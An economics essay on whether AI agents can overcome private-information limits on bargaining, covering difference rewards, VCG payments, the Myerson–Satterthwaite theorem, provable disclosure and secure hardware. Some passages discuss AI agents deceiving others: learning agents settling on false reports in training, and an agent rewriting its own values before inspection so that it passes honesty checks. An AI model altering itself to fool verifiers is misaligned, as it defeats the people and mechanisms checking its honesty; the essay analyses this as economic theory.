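Dᵢ = (the team's total reward) − (the total if i had taken a fixed default action),

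where the default might be to do nothing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that this has the same form as a VCG payment. An agent's utility under the VCG mechanism is likewise the amount it adds to the total. In both cases, the agent cannot affect the amount subtracted, so it can gain only by increasing the total.

Garrido-Merchán illustrates the VCG payments with two items, A and B. The first agent values A at 6, the second values B at 5, and the third values the pair at 9 but has no use for one item alone. Giving A to the first agent and B to the second yields the highest total value, 11. Without the first agent, the best total would be 9, so that agent must gain the difference of 2, which means it pays 4 for A. The second agent also gains 2, so it pays 3 for B.

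The two formulas correspond closely but can give different amounts. A difference reward usually holds the other agents' actions fixed. If the first agent dropped out and nobody else changed what they did, A would go unused and the total would fall to 5, so the first agent's difference reward would be 6 instead of 2. The VCG mechanism lets the other agents reorganise after the first one leaves. Both rules belong to the Groves family but subtract different terms.

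The two rules also have different purposes. VCG payments give agents an incentive to reveal their private values. Difference rewards make it clearer to each agent how its own action affected the team's total reward, which the developer must be able to calculate. Garrido-Merchán proves that when all agents share one reward, replacing it with difference rewards leaves the pure-strategy equilibria unchanged.

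### Why a simulator doesn't have to balance its budget

With values of 0.3 and 0.7, difference rewards give S and B 0.4 each, as VCG payments do, although the deal creates only 0.4 in total. This isn't a problem in a simulator, because the training program records a reward of 0.4 for each agent and nobody has to supply the extra 0.4.

The same approach solves Holmström's problem during training. The program can reward each of the two team members with the project's full earnings, minus the cost of that member's own effort. Each then chooses an effort of 1. The project earns 2, and the program gives out 4 in rewards before subtracting effort costs. No sharing rule could do this, because it can only divide the 2 that the project earns.

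When money belongs to different people, the total can't increase in this way. If S's owner receives 0.4 more, somebody else must have 0.4 less. The table shows how each scheme deals with the obstacle.

| Scheme | Private values? | What the scheme gives up or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Formal contracts | No | Agents can observe everything relevant |
| Gifts that the giver doesn't pay for | Possible | No budget balance |
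| Small, capped promises (Geffner and colleagues) | No | Agents know one another's payoffs |
| Payments before a vote (Kavner) | No | Agents know one another's payoffs |
| Negotiated contracts (Wyse and colleagues) | No | One scoring rule for both agents |
| A reward share for information (Sreenivas and Larson) | Yes | The informed agent commits before it learns the facts |
| Learning what to pay (Helou) | Yes | The agent does not refuse offers strategically |
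| Broker with several principals (Shi and colleagues) | Yes | Either budget balance or a large share of the value |
| Difference rewards (Garrido-Merchán) | No | No budget balance |

### Agents trained by one developer

Suppose one developer owns the computing cluster and trains both S and B to allocate slots among its own jobs. The developer cares only about the total value of the work, so it doesn't matter which agent receives more reward. Neither agent can refuse to take part unless the developer allows it. The developer can therefore use difference rewards, and if training succeeds, the slot should go to the more valuable job every time. Nobody has to cover the average deficit of 1/6, because it is only a number in the training program.

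How the developer calculates the rewards still matters. If it measures what each job was actually worth, a bad allocation lowers both agents' rewards. But if it relies on the agents' own reports and follows the broker's rule, it is an equilibrium for S always to report 0 and B always to report 1, even though both reports are lies, because neither agent can do better by changing its report alone. B then gets every slot, and the average value of the work is 0.5, the same as if the agents had never traded. Learning agents might settle on these reports, and the mistake would be easy to miss because there is no real budget.

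Training both agents doesn't help the developer in the same way if the agents work for different customers, because each customer owns its own gains from the deal. The developer can still give out any rewards it likes during training. But once the agents are in use, one customer pays the other for the slot, and each can refuse a service that loses it money.

### Agents sent by rival owners

Suppose rival companies own S and B, and the agents use the split-the-difference rule for sealed offers. S's owner could train S on the total gain, so that it always asks for its true value, but the owner would lose a lot if B's owner trained B for profit.

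If both agents were honest, each owner would gain 1/12 (about 0.083) on average. Against an honest S, a buyer with value b does best to offer 2b/3. B's owner then gains 1/9 (about 0.111) on average, while S's owner gains 1/27 (about 0.037). Their combined gain is 89% of the first best, more than self-interested agents could achieve in equilibrium, but S's owner receives only a quarter of that gain.

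S's owner therefore has a reason to retrain S to ask for more than the slot is worth to S. In the linear equilibrium, each owner gains about 0.070 on average, and their combined gain falls back to 84% of the first best. Difference rewards could keep both agents reporting their true values only if somebody paid the owners matching amounts of real money. To get every worthwhile deal to go through, a platform would have to pay a subsidy averaging at least 1/6 per pair of agents.

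## Would cheap negotiation and provable disclosure by AI agents remove the obstacle?

Some writers expect AI agents to settle by private bargaining many conflicts that governments now settle by rule. Their argument has three steps:

1. AI agents will make it almost free to find other parties, negotiate with them and enforce agreements.
2. The cost of doing these things is what prevents efficient bargaining.
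3. Bargaining will therefore become efficient.

The boldest version is Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines agents that know their owners' preferences and use them to trade in real time. A delivery truck's agent might pay residents a fee to use their street, or take another route if that is cheaper.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are more cautious. They expect agents to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost, but they leave open whether people will be better off overall. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed nearly £50 million to a research programme based on a similar premise. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) claims that AI is collapsing "Coasean transaction costs".

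### What the optimists say about private values

Shahidi and colleagues warn that markets full of agents may still be inefficient when information is asymmetric, and that consumers' agents may withhold information to get better prices. They also mention that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously, which kept sellers from raising their prices. Cheap agents would also make this kind of concealment easier. ARIA lists information asymmetry among the obstacles to coordination, and the first version of its thesis made success under private information part of the main test. These points don't establish a limit on what bargaining can achieve.

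Krier addresses the problem most directly. He considers a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood, and a resident who demands an absurd price. He proposes a bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single offer to the developer. Krier argues that owners do best by answering honestly, because exaggerating could prevent the deal and everyone gets the same clearing price anyway.

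This doesn't work if every owner has a veto, as the owners of the 100 adjoining plots do. A common price that satisfies everyone must be at least as high as the highest entry, so the owner who made that entry can raise the price by exaggerating. Even with honest entries, that price would average 0.99 per plot, but the developer could pay only 0.75. If the club instead pays each owner the amount they entered, every owner gains by exaggerating.

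Krier also suggests a fee that rises with the price an owner claims. Suppose S must name a price at which B may buy the slot, and must pay half that price as a fee whether or not B buys. S then names 1/4 + s/2, and the scheme achieves 94% of the first-best gain, above the 84% limit for voluntary schemes. But it works by removing S's right to refuse. Even if all sellers share the fee revenue equally, those with values above 1/2 lose from the scheme, and some of them must sell for less than the slot is worth to them.

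### The theorem already assumes free negotiation

In the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, S and B find each other at no cost, exchange as many messages as they like and follow the agreed rule exactly, yet they still cannot always trade efficiently. Private values can therefore prevent efficient bargaining even when there are no negotiation costs.

Suppose lawyers' fees total 0.05 per negotiation. If S and B always negotiate and use the second-best rule, they gain 0.091 on average after fees. Replacing the lawyers with free AI agents would raise this to 0.141, an increase of more than half. Cheaper negotiation cannot recover the remaining 0.026 of the first-best gain, because that loss comes from information rents.

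Economists made this objection long before AI agents existed. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, wrote that some economists draw large conclusions about the role of government from Coase's claim, while others regard it as a mere tautology. He argued that even free bargaining may fail when the parties do not know enough about one another.

If concealment counts as a transaction cost, as Myerson proposed, then it is true by definition that transaction costs prevent efficient bargaining. But the optimistic argument also needs AI agents to reduce those costs, and making negotiation cheaper doesn't weaken an agent's reason to conceal its value. The argument seems to work only because it counts concealment as a transaction cost at first and then leaves it out when claiming that AI agents reduce those costs.

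Laboratory evidence supports the distinction. In *An experimental study of the effect of private information* (McKelvey and Page, 2000), pairs of people bargained with and without knowledge of each other's payoffs. Private information made outcomes significantly less efficient and more dependent on who held the initial right. But bargaining also broke down substantially in ways Coase's claim does not predict, so private information may not be the only obstacle.

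Easier search does help indirectly. If B's agent can approach a hundred owners of similar slots at once, no owner can hold out for much, and the share of the gain lost in an ordinary double auction shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of traders. This is a strong reason to expect AI agents to improve markets for interchangeable goods. Easier search doesn't help with Krier's homeowners, because the developer needs all of them.

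Messages that take little effort to send may also carry less information. A commenter on the Cosmos Institute site, which published Krier's essay, objected that some transaction costs are useful because people reveal what they really want by bearing them. Shahidi and colleagues make a similar point about job applications. If an agent can send a thousand tailored letters, a tailored letter no longer shows that the applicant wants that particular job. They expect platforms to respond by making some messages harder to send.

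### When agents can prove their values

A better reply to the theorem is that AI agents may be able to prove what an outcome is worth to them, which the theorem assumes they cannot do. If S could prove that s is 0.3 and B could prove that b is 0.7, they could trade at 0.5, and neither would need to be paid extra to report its value honestly.

No one has to force S to provide the proof. Suppose both agents know that b is 1, and the price is halfway between 1 and B's best estimate of s.

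- If no seller proves anything, B's estimate is 0.5 and the price is 0.75. A seller with value 0.8 can raise the price to 0.9 by proving its value, and every seller above 0.5 likewise gains from proof.
- B then infers that a silent seller has a value below 0.5. Its estimate falls to 0.25 and the price to 0.625, so sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 provide proof too.
- The process continues until only a seller with value 0 has no reason to speak.

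Silence is therefore bad news for the silent seller, since B treats it as proof that the slot is worth nothing to S.

The proofs don't have to be exact. Suppose each agent can prove only which part of the range from 0 to 1 its value lies in. If B's part is above S's, both can accept a price on the boundary between them. The original problem remains only if both values lie in the same part, and then the possible gain from trade is small.

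| What S and B can prove | Share of the first-best gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% |
| Which half of the range | 96% |
| Which fifth of the range | 99.4% |
| The exact value | 100% |

These figures assume that S and B use the best voluntary scheme after seeing each other's proofs. On that assumption, rough but reliable evidence would remove most of the loss, so provable disclosure is a much stronger reason for optimism than cheap negotiation.

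### Why an agent might still stay silent

Everything so far depends on S and B sharing the gain once the values are known. Suppose instead that B makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If S proves that s is 0.3, B offers 0.3 and keeps the whole gain. If S cannot prove anything, B offers b/2, and S gains 0.04 on average when s is 0.3.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses games of this kind, in which the informed side doesn't want the other side to know everything. It shows that being able to provide evidence can leave the informed side worse off in some equilibria. In the slot example, B might treat silence as proof that s is 0 and offer almost nothing. S then gains nothing from silence and may as well disclose. Trade becomes efficient and the total gain rises from 1/8 to 1/6, but S's average gain falls from 1/24 to zero.

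S's owner would therefore prefer an agent that cannot prove its value, and would pay up to about 0.04 per negotiation for one. But B might treat this choice as a refusal to disclose, so making it helps only if the owner has another plausible reason.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

S could avoid exploitation by disclosing its value only to an agent that has already committed to a fair price. This is hard for people to arrange because S must trust B's promise before seeing how B behaves. If S and B were programs that could read each other's code, S could check B's promise before disclosing its value.

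DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) studied agents that can make both their actions and their disclosures conditional on one another's commitments, and gave conditions under which the outcome is ex post efficient. For the slot, S's program could work like this:

1. Check whether B's program will prove b and accept a price halfway between the two proven values.
2. If so, prove s, and trade at that price if b exceeds s.
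3. Otherwise, disclose nothing and make an ordinary sealed offer.

If B runs the mirror image of this program, S and B trade at 0.5 when their values are 0.4 and 0.6. With ordinary sealed offers, they would not trade. On average, they split the full gain of 1/6 equally.

Some agents would still prefer the sealed-offer game to disclosure. A buyer with value 0.9 expects to gain about 0.21 in that game's linear equilibrium but only about 0.20 by disclosing, because a buyer that discloses no longer receives a rent for honesty. Every buyer with a value above about 0.85 has the same preference. But if only those buyers refuse to disclose, S will ask a refusing buyer for at least 0.85, and the buyer with value 0.9 can gain no more than 0.05. Provided that S's program adjusts its sealed offer in this way, the threat of treating refusal as a sign of a high value again leads everyone to disclose.

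*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) criticises conditional commitments because they require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and because different agents' commitments may be incompatible. A company might refuse to show its bargaining program to a rival, since the code could reveal how the company bargains in its other deals.

### Secure hardware

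Secure hardware could let agents inspect each other without showing anything to their owners. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the sale of inventions. An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but can use it without paying once the inventor has explained it. The paper's solution uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer that keeps outsiders from seeing or changing what a program does.

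1. The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into the protected environment, and the investor's agent gets a budget.
2. The inventor's agent shows the whole invention to the investor's agent.
3. The two agents agree on a price or walk away.
4. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes everything.

Suppose the invention is worth 0.5 with the investor's help and 0.2 without it. In the model, the agents share the gain of 0.3 equally, so the investor pays 0.35. Without the hardware, the inventor would keep the idea secret and neither side would gain anything.

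The hardware only protects inventions up to a certain value, because someone might break into it. Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret among several providers, so that several would have to collude to open it. By their formula, if each provider's breach has a 50% chance of detection, an invention is protected when it is worth up to the penalty if one provider could open it alone, and up to 21 times the penalty if three would have to collude. ARIA considers secure hardware already practical but with weaker guarantees than cryptography, and suggests using it where the stakes are low.

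*NDAI Agreements* solves a different problem from the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem's. In its model, only the inventor has private information, showing the invention proves what it is worth, and a deal practically always creates a gain. The hardware prevents theft of the invention. When S and B trade a slot, neither can steal anything by learning the other's value, and their difficulty is finding out what those values are.

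Hardware that deletes records of failed negotiations would still be useful to S and B. They could disclose their values without weakening their position in later deals, and the hardware could guarantee that both programs follow the agreed rule. But the theorem holds even with a perfectly trustworthy mediator who keeps secrets and follows the rule. Secure hardware can provide such a mediator in practice. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, it must also be able to check that the disclosed values are true.

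### Whose value does the proof show?

Secure hardware can prove that B's agent has instructions to pay no more than 0.5, but not that the slot is worth only 0.5 to B's owner. An owner who values the slot at 0.7 can write 0.5 into the program before anyone inspects it, and the proof of the agent's instructions will still be valid.

The owner now does the shading instead of the agent. If the agents trade at the price halfway between the two verified figures, their owners are playing Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-offer game through them, with the same equilibria. The revelation principle applies to this arrangement too, so the 84% limit still holds.

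Stephenson and colleagues recognise a version of the problem, in which an investor gives its agent a low budget to capture more of the gain. Suppose an invention is worth 0.8 with investment and 0.16 without it, so the ordinary price would be 0.48. With a budget of 0.3, the agent can credibly refuse to pay more, and the inventor does better to accept 0.3 than to leave. But if the inventor could earn 0.4 alone, the same budget would prevent a worthwhile deal. They suggest remedies that include inspecting the budget beforehand, which would reveal the limit but not what the investor would have been willing to pay.

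If an agent had its own goals and no owner, inspection would have to cover its history as well as its current code. Its value would be somewhere in the code, but the agent might have changed that value before inspection. ARIA's examples of credible commitments include an agent changing its own goal. Suppose S values the slot at 0.3 and expects B to disclose its true value. Before inspection, S could change itself so that it really does value the slot at about 0.53, its best ask against an honest buyer. It could then pass any test of honesty and would turn down a buyer with value 0.5.

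An agent cannot prove a value that its owner does not yet know, and when the owner is a person, nobody may have measured it. Shahidi and colleagues note that people cannot fully state their preferences, and that agents may misunderstand what people do state. They expect this to be a smaller problem for someone selling a house, who mainly cares about price and speed, than for someone buying one, who may care about dozens of things. According to the economics blog Knowledge Problem, people often discover their preferences by seeing results, and specifying goals and monitoring agents become the main costs once other transaction costs fall.

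Firms may have better evidence. B's owner might have a signed contract that pays 0.7 if the job finishes tonight, and S's owner might have a rival offer for the slot. But either could choose which documents to show. S would show a rival offer of 0.6 and leave out a message withdrawing it. Stephenson and colleagues describe the same danger with cryptographic proofs of selected facts. In their example, a buyer who wants a forklift receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds, then discovers that the product is an elephant.

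Checking everything would avoid this but costs money. In the uniform case, perfect proof raises the average gain by only 0.026 over the best voluntary scheme. If auditing both agents costs more than that, they are better off bargaining without proof. Verification therefore makes most sense where the stakes are large and records already exist, as in a sale between two companies, and much less sense for a resident's dislike of diesel fumes.

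### Signing before the values are known

Cheap agents could also help S and B sign an efficient contract before they know their values. Owners seldom know early enough whom they will deal with, but an agent could sign standing contracts with thousands of possible partners on the day its owner starts using it, for less than any human lawyer would charge.

Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents might begin negotiating summer-2027 rentals in January 2026. They make this point about patience, but starting early also matters for private information, because a family that doesn't yet know how much it will want a particular house has little to conceal. This is probably the most direct way easier negotiation could reduce the loss from private values.

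The contract must still bind both sides later, and an owner who starts using an agent only when a job is waiting has missed the chance to sign early.

### Who would pay the subsidy?

A platform could make trade efficient by covering the shortfall itself. For S and B, that costs at least 1/6 per pair on average, while the total gain rises by only 0.026 compared with the second-best scheme. The platform would pay $6.40 for each extra dollar of gain. The subsidy goes to S and B, so most of it is not wasted, but the platform needs a reason to give it to them.

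The broker might recover the subsidy through subscriptions. Under its scheme, S and B each gain 1/6 on average, so each could pay a membership fee of 1/12 and still gain. The two fees cover the subsidy exactly. But the agents must pay before they know their values, which makes the subscription another form of early contract. If they can join one deal at a time, those with little to gain will stay out.

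A platform might also pay the subsidy to attract customers. Shahidi and colleagues expect some companies to give agents away and earn money from advertising, phones or delivery services. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that such agents may serve "shadow principals", such as platforms and advertisers, as well as their users. A platform that learns what every user would pay could later use this information to set personal prices. Users who expect this have a new reason to hide their values, which the subsidy does not offset because it was only large enough to keep them honest in the current deal.

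Governments have other motives, but the public funding in these proposals wouldn't cover the information rents. Krier suggests vouchers so that poor people can afford capable agents, and Stephenson and colleagues suggest subsidies for secure hardware. Both would make bargaining more widely available. A government that paid the rents from taxes would have to raise 1/6 to create an extra 0.026 of value, so the subsidy would do more harm than good if taxation wastes more than about 16% of what it raises. Vickrey had the same doubt about his public trading agency in 1961.

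Fraud could make the subsidy far more expensive. S and B can cheat the broker by lying together, and a single owner who secretly controlled both agents could do the same with unnecessary trades. Shahidi and colleagues warn that AI agents will make false identities harder to detect. A platform would have to establish who owns each agent before offering the money, but separate owners could still collude.
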